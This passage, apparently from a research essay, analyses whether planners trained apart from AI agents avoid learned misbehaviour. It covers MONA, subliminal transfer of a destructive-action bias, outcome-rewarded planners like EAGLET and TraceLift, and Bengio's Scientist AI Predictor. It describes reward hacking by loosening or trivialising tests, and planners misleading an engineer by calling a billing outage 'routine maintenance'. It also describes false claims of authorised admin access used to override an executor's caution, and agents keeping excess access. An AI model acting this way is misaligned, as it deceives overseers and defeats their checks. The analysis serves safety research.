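The Google DeepMind researchers tried this on a small coding agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The agent first read a description of a programming problem and wrote ten test cases. A language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the hard cases. The agent then wrote a program and earned a second reward for passing its own tests.

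Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA version used the same two rewards but did not use the second to train the test-writing step. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. The pattern held across ten runs of each method. The set-up was somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

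A migration planner can likewise choose an easier check by counting the orders instead of comparing their contents. If the plan is later rewarded when the check passes, the planner does better by choosing the count, because it is easier to pass. That advantage disappears if an engineer scores the check when the planner proposes it.

However, the approval must not come from trying the action out. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewriting. MONA prevented this when a language model gave the approval, but the hints returned when the approval came from letting a frozen model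 finish the task and scoring its decision. So a judge that runs the plan in a simulator and rewards the result brings back much of the problem the developer wanted to avoid. EAGLET raises a similar worry because it trains a planner with a reward that depends on its executor's success.

MONA also leaves the planner with an incentive to impress the overseer, which is easier when a plan is too long to check properly. The planner also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. They also point out that removing the incentive for reward hacks doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A planner could pick up such habits from its starting weights or its examples.

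### Traits hidden in the example plans

A developer who trains a planner on an agent's plans can read them and delete any step that loosens a test. But models can also pass on traits through data that show no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter removes everything except the numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the lists then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

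Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and the student shared a base model. Their mathematical explanation is that if both start from the same weights, a training step on the teacher's outputs tends to move the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers the related explanation that the student has to share the internal structures through which the teacher's preference for cats made certain numbers slightly more likely in its outputs. If training on similar data doesn't produce those structures, the two models can share them only by starting from the same weights.

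The condition is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models that exist in many near-identical versions. They counted a student as having picked up the trait only if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparison student did. When a 160-million-parameter Pythia model taught a copy of itself, 97% of the students met this standard, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. A few students of unrelated teachers still showed large gains.

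Studies also disagree about how robust the effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3, Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the size of the LoRA add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia with full fine-tuning. Even if transfer does require LoRA in larger models, it would remain a concern for anyone who uses LoRA to train a planner with limited compute. The SEAL-0 planner and the replanning version of Plan-and-Act were both trained with a variant of LoRA.

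*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a bias towards destructive actions, which is closer to an agentic disposition than a favourite animal is. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B this bias by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks with one-line plans that used deletion tools. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "purge" or "wipe", and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

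On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials. The original model did so in 1.2%. The student only wrote plans that were never executed, so this is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a habit can pass from one model's plans to another's. In a separate test where the student's actions took effect, 33.9% of its attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

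Some of the increase comes from the form of the examples. The biased teacher wrote very short plans, and a student that imitates them commits to an action without investigating. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher on the same tasks with reversible actions, and its student reached 6.9%. The results also varied widely between training runs, with the three biased students scoring 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

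Better filtering didn't help. A language model checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and flagged only one, and students trained without that plan were no safer on average. The filter itself may have passed on part of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the student could have learned something from which plans were missing. But the habit also passed between larger models when the filter had removed very little of their data, and Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried it.

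Changing the model family weakened the transfer but did not reliably stop it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs, though one run ended well below 16.2%.

This matters most when a developer has the company's best agent write example plans and trains an earlier checkpoint of the same model on them, which may be the most natural way to build a planner. The teacher and student then share a base, as in the experiments where transfer was largest. The SEAL-0 planner is at less risk because GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B come from different families. Plan-and-Act has some protection because GPT-4o rewrote the demonstrator's runs as plans in its own words. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that paraphrasing destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, but Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that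 passed preferences between model families through ordinary text.

Dang and colleagues' result has several limitations. Their teacher learned its habit from fine-tuning on 150 examples, and a habit learned through long reinforcement learning might transfer more or less easily. The students nearly always obeyed when the prompt explicitly forbade destruction. Students also inherited nothing from a teacher trained to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, although that teacher's habit was weaker. If agentic habits depend mostly on the tool formats and error messages of agent sessions, as some of the earlier evidence suggests, plain written plans might not transmit them well.

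### Agent transcripts in the base model

A planner can also learn from agents during mid-training, long before its developer collects any plans. Singhal and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 as coding models with an agentic mid-training stage, in addition to NVIDIA's own recipe. NVIDIA's trajectories came from more than ten agent frameworks, including Codex and Claude Code. The team used the best trajectories for fine-tuning and the rest, including runs by older teacher models, for mid-training.

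Other developers have similar stages. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), on a model for command-line agents, describes running an agent on over a million task instances and keeping the valid and complete trajectories for mid-training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a stage with about 200 billion tokens of agent data and reasoning material. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) says mid-training is meant to give the base model "a strong inductive bias for agentic behavior", which means a tendency to act like an agent before any fine-tuning.

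Even a limited number of transcripts may have an effect. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model with an agentic mid-training stage of 340 billion tokens, and reports a significant improvement on agent tasks within the first 34 billion. A developer who reduces the share of transcripts without removing them all could therefore keep much of their influence.

This is still imitation rather than training on the outcomes of actions. The published gains are in benchmark scores, which measure ability, not whether mid-training makes a model persistent or prone to gaming tests. The earlier result by Hahm and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful web tasks after imitating successful runs. But mid-training is followed by a lot of fine-tuning on plans, which could weaken or strengthen any tendencies the model picked up from the transcripts.

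### What a developer would have to exclude

To keep a planner entirely free of action training, a developer would have to start from weights that were not trained on agent transcripts. The developer could take the model before mid-training on transcripts, or run that stage without them. Open base models make this easier in principle. Tongyi DeepResearch added its agentic stage to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, so anyone can take the same base without that stage. The developer would still need to know whether the base model's own training data included agent transcripts.

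The example plans would have to come from people, or from a model that meets the same conditions. If only an agent can write good enough plans, that agent should at least come from a different model family, and another model should rewrite its plans. The developer should also avoid training the planner on the agent's full token probabilities, a common way to copy a large model into a smaller one. Tang and colleagues found that these probabilities passed on preferences more consistently than sampled text did, and with less training.

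Any judge would have to score the plan as written, without running it or simulating the result. An agent checkpoint is still a poor choice of judge, because it might give high scores to plans that complete a task regardless of the consequences, and the planner would then learn to write such plans openly.

The results of actions can also influence a planner through the developer's decisions, such as adding the 5,000 extra plans in Plan-and-Act or choosing a checkpoint by how well an executor does with its plans. Choosing a checkpoint is a much weaker influence than reinforcement learning on actions. Picking the best of 16 gives the planner at most four bits of information about what succeeds, whereas reinforcement learning applies many thousands of rewards directly to the weights.

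Training can't exclude the influence of outcomes altogether, nor should it. Engineers base migration plans on how earlier migrations went, and Goel and colleagues' rubrics draw on the lessons of finished studies. Consequence-invariant training excludes only feedback from the results of the planner's own plans, and these human records contain none. A planner that learns from them will pick up human shortcuts, but the records don't come from an optimizer searching for tricks that fool an automatic test.

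None of the three published planners meets all of these conditions. Goel and colleagues' planner has the cleanest reward, but like the other two it started from a finished instruction-tuned model, so it inherited any action training that model had received. If a developer can't exclude everything, the first thing to exclude should probably be the planner's own reinforcement learning on actions, since it applies by far the strongest pressure, followed by example plans from an agent with the same base model. Excluding transcripts from mid-training seems less urgent, but they are the hardest to remove later, because the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat all the training after it.

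## Does a planner rewarded for its executor's success count as separate?

Some researchers train planners that never act but still learn from the results of actions. During training, an executor with frozen weights carries out each plan, and the planner's reward depends on how well the executor does.

### Two objectives with one difference

Suppose a model π receives a task *x* and writes a plan *p*. A frozen executor ρ then produces a run *e*, which earns a reward *r*(*e*). Training the planner maximizes

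E[ *r*(*e*) ], where *p* comes from π(*p* | *x*) and *e* comes from ρ(*e* | *x*, *p*)

For an agent that writes a plan and then acts on it, training maximizes

E[ *r*(*e*) ], where *p* comes from π(*p* | *x*) and *e* comes from π(*e* | *x*, *p*)

A planner rewarded for its executor's success differs from a reused agent only in that another model's weights produce the run. The agent can earn more reward by planning better or by carrying out its plans better, but the planner can only change its plans. Its training update drops the term for the agent's later tokens and keeps the term for the plan's tokens. In the earlier example of the failing test, the planner could therefore still go from loosening the test in 5% of its plans to loosening it in 89%, provided the executor follows the plans and succeeds as often as the agent does.

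Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, describe this arrangement as reinforcement learning. They train small open-weight models to write advice for frozen frontier models. The advice is the small model's action, and the frontier model's response is part of the environment.

### One plan at the start

In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called EAGLET that writes a single plan before the executor begins. First, DeepSeek-V3.1-Think read records of successful runs and wrote a plan for each. Two executors then attempted each task with and without the plan. One was an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, and the other was a copy that reinforcement learning had made much better at such tasks. The researchers discarded any plan that lowered either executor's score and fine-tuned a third copy of Llama on the rest.

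Reinforcement learning came next. For each executor, a plan earned nothing unless it raised the executor's score above what it achieved without a plan. If it did, the plan earned

(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

where *n* is the number of steps the executor took without the plan, *m* is the number it took with it, and α is 0.2. The planner received the sum for the two executors, plus one point for correct formatting.

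Si and colleagues tested EAGLET on simulated science experiments, household chores and online shopping. EAGLET raised GPT-4.1's average score from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1, though the training used neither model. The table shows what each stage contributed on the household chores, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| Planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 |
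| EAGLET, reinforcement learning only | 77.0 |
| EAGLET, fine-tuning only | 79.6 |
| EAGLET, both stages, rewarded for one executor's raw score | 81.5 |
| EAGLET, both stages, full reward | 84.0 |

Reinforcement learning supplied 4.4 of the 8.5 points that EAGLET added. Without it, the planner would still be about as good as GPT-4.1 on these tasks. Its training would still depend on the executors' results, because their scores determined which plans it imitated.

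The bonus for saving steps is large. In one household task, GPT-4.1 had to put a hot cup in a cabinet. Without a plan, it heated a mug instead, declared the task complete and repeated itself until the 30-step limit. With EAGLET's plan, it finished in 16 steps. In training, those step counts would earn a reward of 1.2¹⁴, or about 12.8, whereas a plan that turned failure into success without saving any steps would earn 1. The bonus is reasonable for household chores, but in the retailer's database migration it would favour leaving out the comparison of old and new orders, which takes time and rarely changes whether a cursory final check passes.

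### A new instruction at every step

*Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for using websites that has a planner, an actor that clicks and types, and a memory manager that retrieves notes on past successes. At every step, the planner looks at the current screen and the actor's recent moves, updates the plan and gives the actor a single next step.

The researchers froze the actor and memory manager and trained the planner on 320 tasks from Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and Allrecipes. After each run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave the whole trajectory a score of 1, 3 or 5. It scored each trajectory three times, and the most common score became the reward for everything the planner wrote during the run. For comparison, they trained single models to do the whole job. The table gives average success rates, in percent, across nine groups of tasks, five of them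 from outside the training websites.

| Model | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained | Three roles, untrained | Three roles, planner trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9 | 21.1 | 12.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5 | 26.1 | 27.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

Training the planner accounts for 11.6 of the 16.1 points the smallest model gained between the first and last columns, or 72%. It accounts for 34% of the gain for the 7B model but only 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, where nearly all the gain came from dividing the work. Training Qwen3-VL-8B as a planner raised its scores on three of the four training websites but lowered them on four of the five other groups.

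The gains may also be overstated. The judge that supplied the reward read the planner's text as well as the screenshots, and its criteria included whether the reasoning was coherent. A planner could therefore raise its score by describing a run well. Wu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of 100 runs, but they used the same judge model to measure success on eight of the nine groups of tasks. For the ninth group, about Wikipedia, a model compared the agent's answers with known correct ones. On these tasks, training the planner added 8 points for the 3B model and 3 for the 7B model, but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3. The Wikipedia tasks also came from outside the training websites, which could explain some of the difference.

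A planner that sees every result and chooses every next step is hard to distinguish from an agent that uses another model to carry out its actions. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a small advisor reads the interaction before each response from Gemini or Claude and either gives advice or stays silent. As in agent training, a single reward covers the whole episode. Over so many turns, the planner can learn to recover from errors and keep going, which is one way it could become persistent. EAGLET, by contrast, writes its plan before execution begins and does not observe the steps that follow.

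### Rewarding good reasoning as well as results

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, point out that a reward for success alone can reinforce reasoning that was right for the wrong reasons. Their method, TraceLift, trains a planner to write a short passage of reasoning about a mathematics or coding problem. A frozen executor uses the passage to write the answer or program, and an automatic check marks it. The reward for a passage is

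0.5 × *c* + 0.5 × *m* × *u*

Here *c* is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The quality score *m*, between 0 and 1, comes from a model that reads the problem and the passage but not the answer. The uplift *u* is the executor's success rate with the passage minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts in each condition.

With Qwen2.5-7B, TraceLift raised the average score on four coding tests from 50.5% to 54.9%, compared with 52.3% for a planner rewarded only for correct answers. On mathematics, the scores were 46.5% before training, 64.7% with the simpler reward and 69.2% with TraceLift. Qwen3-4B started at 71.2% on mathematics and gained only 1.1 points. Reinforcement learning seems to add less when the model is already good at the task, as it did with Wu and colleagues' planners, though all of these models are small.

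The quality score might look like a safeguard against tricks, but it's a weak one. Han and colleagues show that, once GRPO has removed whatever is the same for every passage on a problem, a passage's average credit is proportional to

(1 + *m*) × *u*

Good reasoning can at most double a passage's credit, and poor reasoning can't reduce the credit below the uplift, *u*. Suppose an executor that could edit its tests passes 30% of the time without a plan, 50% with an honest plan and 100% with a plan to loosen the tests. The honest plan's uplift is 0.2, so its credit is at most 0.4. The test-loosening plan's uplift is 0.7, so its credit is at least 0.7 even if the quality model gives it zero. TraceLift's executors couldn't edit the tests, so this problem didn't arise in the experiments.

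A developer could instead subtract points for bad reasoning, but would need a judge that can detect it. Han and colleagues replaced their trained quality model with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B judge using the same criteria, and the judge gave 573 of 600 passages a perfect score.

### The case that outcome rewards restore agency

On one reading, a planner rewarded for its executor's success is already a kind of agent. Training selects its text for the results it produces, through whatever effects the text has on its readers. Han and colleagues describe a passage of reasoning as a treatment applied to a frozen executor, and use uplift to measure its effect. Such a planner fails the standard of consequence-invariant training, because the effects of its outputs directly determine its updates.

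Having no tools does little to restrict a planner if a capable executor does whatever the plan says. *Planner Matters!* found that enlarging the planner improved results more than enlarging either of the other parts, which suggests that results depend heavily on what the planner writes. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the executor to understand and follow the planner's plans, then freezes the executor and trains the planner. This sequence could make the executor follow plans more faithfully, but it may also make the executor less likely to question a bad one.

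The planner could also learn to influence a cautious executor. Suppose an executor normally stops to ask the engineer before using an administrator account, and stopping counts as a failed run. A plan containing the line "the engineer has already authorized administrator access" would then succeed more often, whether or not the line is true. The planner could learn to include such lines without having a concept of deception.

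None of these papers reports a planner doing this, and the tasks gave it little reason to, since executors seldom refuse to move a cup or search a shop. But Asawa and colleagues showed that an advisor can learn hidden facts about people from rewards alone. Their advisor helped write media reviews for named users, each with a preference that the prompt didn't state. Across this and two other personalization tasks, trained advisors brought GPT-5's reward to between 85% and 100%, compared with 40–60% for methods that optimize a fixed prompt. The personalization was useful here, but a planner might learn which details an approving engineer tends to overlook in much the same way.

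### The case that the planner is still safer

On the other reading, the planner still counts as separate because of what this training leaves out. EAGLET's planner never works around an error message or retries a blocked command during training, so training can't reinforce those actions. The executor's weights don't change either, so its refusals and permission checks remain unless the planner's text leads it to abandon them. A developer can also restrict the executor's tools without retraining the planner.

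The planner's output is also short enough to read. TraceLift's passages averaged 136 tokens late in training, compared with 166 under the simpler reward. The software-engineering agents mentioned earlier produced about 131,000 tokens per attempt. A migration plan would be much longer than a passage about one coding problem, but an engineer could still read it all.

This kind of reward is also easier to inspect. A developer can run the same plan several times, compare the results with runs that had no plan, and read the plans that received the highest rewards. Repeated runs also make a sound plan less likely to lose credit over a single typing error, but they don't catch a plan to loosen the test, since that plan would pass every time.

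Some evidence suggests that these planners succeed by giving sensible advice rather than by exploiting quirks of one executor. EAGLET was trained with two Llama models and still helped GPT-5. Agrawal and colleagues found that advisors trained with Gemini also helped Claude, and vice versa. A private code between a planner and its executor wouldn't transfer like this, but ordinary persuasion or a plan to loosen a test probably would.

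The amount of training may also matter. EAGLET used about 50 iterations of reinforcement learning, while the comparison agent trained on the same tasks needed about 400. Fewer iterations give the planner less time to discover and strengthen a trick, though a developer could train for longer to get a better planner.

### A plan that misleads its approver

The papers above train planners without a human approver, but real plans often need approval. Suppose the retailer adds approval to training (the numbers here are invented). The planner proposes a migration, an engineer approves or rejects it, and an executor carries out the approved plans. The reward is 1 if the migration passes its final checks and 0 if it fails or the engineer rejects the plan. One way of doing the migration takes the billing system down for two hours, but the checks don't penalize the outage.

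| What the plan does | Chance of approval | Chance of success if approved | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that billing will be down for two hours | 60% | 90% | 0.540 |
| Calls the same outage "routine maintenance" | 95% | 90% | 0.855 |
| Avoids the outage with a slower method | 95% | 70% | 0.665 |

The first two plans have the same effect on the database. The second earns more reward only because the engineer doesn't realize what it involves. It also earns more than the third plan, which the engineer would probably prefer after hearing about the outage. Suppose the starting model writes these plans 70%, 5% and 25% of the time. With the same drift penalty as in the test-loosening example, training to the optimum would raise the misleading plan's share from 5% to about 43%.

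This is Drexler's argument about advisers, with an executor added. His remedy, rewarding results on the condition that the client accepts, also works here. The retailer could run every plan in a test copy of the database, whatever the engineer decided, and leave the decision out of the reward. The first two plans would then both average 0.90, so the planner would gain nothing from the misleading wording. But the slower plan would average 0.70, so the retailer would also have to penalize outages in the reward. Otherwise the planner would learn to propose plans that openly cause outages, and the engineer would have to keep rejecting them.

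Leaving the executor's response to the plan out of the planner's reward is harder than leaving out the engineer's approval, because the executor's response produces the result being rewarded. To remove the planner's incentive to talk the executor out of its caution, the developer would have to stop treating justified pauses as failures or have a judge penalize false claims in the plan.

### Where to draw the line

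How much this separation helps depends on the concern. One concern is that an agent has practised pushing through obstacles. A planner like EAGLET avoids most of this problem, as long as its starting weights and example plans don't bring the habit back. A planner that gives a new instruction at every step avoids much less of it. Another concern is that training selects plans for their results, including plans that get those results by misleading a reader. Neither design avoids this problem, and separate weights make little difference.

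It therefore seems right to call these models dedicated planners, but not to say they were trained without rewards for the results of actions. That description could loosely fit EAGLET before its reinforcement learning stage.

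## Could a predictor without goals do the planning?

All the planners described so far write plans. Under a stricter separation, the trained model would only answer questions about plans, such as whether the retailer would lose any orders by following one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, which they called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

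The 2025 proposal combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that answers questions. People could use the system to do scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, or help build more capable AI safely. According to the proposal, the system's predictions would also be enough to design experiments, a kind of planning, without any agent trained by reinforcement learning.

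*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory of the Predictor, the component that answers the questions.

### How the Predictor works

The Predictor deals only in statements that are either true or false. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true. Training pushes this estimate towards

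*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

*D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* observations. The prior *P*₀ assigns probabilities to possible causal models of the world before seeing any data, favouring models with short descriptions. The Bayesian posterior *P*ₙ is the result of reweighting those probabilities by how well each model explains the data. Nobody can calculate *P*ₙ exactly, so the Predictor approximates it.

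Each question therefore has one correct answer given the data, regardless of who asks or how they will use the answer. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest in this sense. It can still be wrong if the data are thin or misleading.

### Recording claims as claims

A language model trained to continue text also learns to imitate the people who wrote it, including their aims. To avoid this, Scientist AI's developers would rewrite the training data so that every record is a true observation. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs would count as facts, and nearly everything else would be recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time. For example, a website's statement that the Earth is flat would become evidence about the website.

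The Predictor treats the truth of the claim as a separate variable to estimate. Suppose the retailer is considering a copying tool and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is safe, meaning it has no bugs that lose data (the numbers are invented). The vendor says the tool is safe. A vendor would say so 95% of the time about a safe tool and 80% of the time about an unsafe one, so the claim raises the probability only to 64%. The retailer then runs a trial, which a safe tool passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 89%.

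Agent transcripts would be handled the same way. A transcript in which an agent loosens a failing test would be treated as a record of what the agent did, and the Predictor would be trained to explain why the agent did it.

This depends on whether the distinction holds in areas where almost all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should, because one fact can explain many people's statements, but they treat this as an assumption to test. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also want to train the Predictor from scratch, because a pretrained language model has already learned from unmarked text.

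### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training as training in which no signal favours a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This rules out choosing among checkpoints by how well things went after deployment. Developers may add later outcomes to the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations to explain.

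The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. This creates a difficulty, because some forecasts change what they are about. If the Predictor gives a migration a 95% chance of success, the engineers might skip the rehearsal and make it less likely to succeed. Training therefore asks hypothetical questions, such as how likely success would be if the engineers saw the figure 95%. In formal terms, a released forecast *q* should satisfy

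*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(forecast = *q*))

where "do" means that someone sets the forecast to *q* from outside. Several values may satisfy this equation. A self-fulfilling forecast is an opportunity to steer, since the Predictor could pick whichever accurate answer leads to a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to explicit rules outside the Predictor.

### The mirror-symmetry example

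Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what the training is meant to prevent. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor forecasts the chance of a step to the right. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. A lower forecast sets the chance to 25%, and a higher one sets it to 75%.

Since every forecast in this range is accurate, requiring accuracy alone doesn't prevent the Predictor from steering the marker. To bring the marker to +3, the Predictor could forecast 75% whenever the marker is below 3 and 25% whenever it is above. The marker would then drift to 3 and stay near it.

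Now swap left and right throughout the future by reversing every random draw and every possible forecast. The mirrored future is exactly as likely under the prior as the original, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two alike. If *b*(*z*) is its forecast at position *z* minus 50%, this means

*b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*)

At position 0 the forecast has to be 50%, because 0 is its own mirror image. The steering Predictor forecasts 75% there, and it pushes right at both +1 and −1, when it should push in opposite directions. An invariant Predictor can pull towards +3 on the positive side only if it pulls equally towards −3 on the negative side. A marker that starts at 0 is then equally likely to end up near +3 or −3.

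Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this protection. A Predictor could still steer the marker towards 0, because pushing left from the positive side and right from the negative side satisfies the equation. The argument also depends on a prior that assigns equal probability to mirrored forecasts. In a second version, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, and an invariant Predictor can't steer it towards any position.

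The protection is harder to apply to real plans because it needs an equally likely alternative to swap with the outcome in question. It isn't obvious what alternative would mirror a completed database migration or an agent keeping its administrator account. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on the number of such symmetries, but they don't analyse this.

The exact posterior has the symmetry, and training is supposed to preserve it by not favouring a Predictor that steers right over its mirror image. Training could still produce a Predictor without the symmetry by accident, because a particular Predictor's errors can be lopsided.

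### What the safety bound claims and assumes

The paper's main theorem deals with such accidents. It assumes that the Predictor works behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that, according to the Predictor's own forecasts, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail still raises the odds of that harm beyond a limit people set, compared with giving no answers.

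Imagine sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then at every step of training,

chance of having a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

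With invented values of one in a billion for *R* and 1,000 for *C*, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because the dangerous share of every band is at most *C* × *R* by definition. The substantive argument is about why *C* and *R* should be small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect *C* to be modest because training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors.

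The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the intuition relies heavily on independence, and a neural network's errors are rarely independent. One bad generalization, such as treating anything in a caring tone as harmless, could cause thousands of the errors at once. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the loss barely penalizes harmful errors. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that *R* is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

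Two further assumptions are that the prior and the data are not rigged to favour some outcome, and that the exact posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish the second assumption, because ten decisions that each carry a 1% risk add up to a risk of nearly 10%.

For a planner, the most important limit is that the bound covers harm from hidden agendas, which need coordination, but not from deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. A single wrong forecast that loses the retailer a day's orders would be outside it.

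### Three migration plans

The Predictor only returns probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues have a scaffold produce the plans. The scaffold is ordinary code that calls the Predictor and other tools. In Lu and Bengio's (2026) account in *AI SAFETY*, the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and explicit criteria determine whether an action goes ahead, needs more checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer fallback. In their example of a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole.

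The scaffold can get its candidate plans from an untrusted agent. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that the component that generates ideas needn't be neutral if a neutral estimator checks its output. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The retailer could therefore keep using its coding agent to draft migration plans and use the Predictor to judge them.

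Suppose the agent drafts three plans, and the retailer defines harm as losing orders or taking the shop offline for more than ten minutes. If the retailer leaves its old database alone, the chance of such harm over the same period is 0.5%. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of harm | Odds of harm compared with no migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Copy everything in one night and compare the number of orders | 90% | 8% | 17 times |
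| B. Write to both databases for a week and compare the orders' contents | 85% | 1% | 2 times |
| C. Same as B, but give the agent a permanent administrator account so that it never has to stop and ask | 93% | 1% | 2 times |

The scaffold first rejects any plan that at least triples the odds of harm, which rules out plan A. It then picks the remaining plan with the highest chance of success, which is plan C. The first rule has the same form as the guardrail in the 2026 paper, which compares the logarithm of the odds with and without the action. The threshold here would be ln 3, or about 1.1.

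The Predictor's answers to both questions were accurate, and the administrator account does make the migration more likely to succeed. The retailer's mistake was forgetting to ask about access. If the retailer adds "the agent keeps more access than it needs" to its definition of harm, the Predictor should estimate plan C's chance of harm at close to 100%, and the scaffold will choose plan B.

The Predictor's answers can also come with reasons. A component called the Explainer suggests unobserved facts that might matter, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. For plan B, it might suggest that an unlisted billing job writes straight to the old tables. If there is a 30% chance of such a job, and the plan succeeds 60% of the time with the job and 95% without it, the overall chance of success is

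0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845

which the table rounds to 85%. The scaffold could then search the code for the job. Bengio and colleagues allow tool use of this kind, as long as the results only inform the answer and never train the Predictor to influence events.

Misleading wording in a plan should affect the Predictor less than it would affect a hurried engineer. If a plan describes a two-hour billing outage as "routine maintenance", the Predictor treats that phrase as something the plan's author wrote and predicts separately whether billing will go down.

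### Does choosing the best plan bring the optimization back?

One objection is that the scaffold in this example is itself optimizing for consequences. It generates options, predicts their results and picks the one that scores best, so it could fairly be called an agent. It picked Plan C because that plan scored best, and action training might favour Plan C for the same reason.

Selecting plans by their predicted success can have as strong an effect as reinforcement learning. Suppose a scaffold collects 100 plans from the earlier model, which loosens the failing test in 5% of its plans, and then picks the plan most likely to pass. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one plan loosens the test, and an accurate Predictor would rank that plan first because the trick always works. Training the model to the optimum raised the share of such plans only to about 89%.

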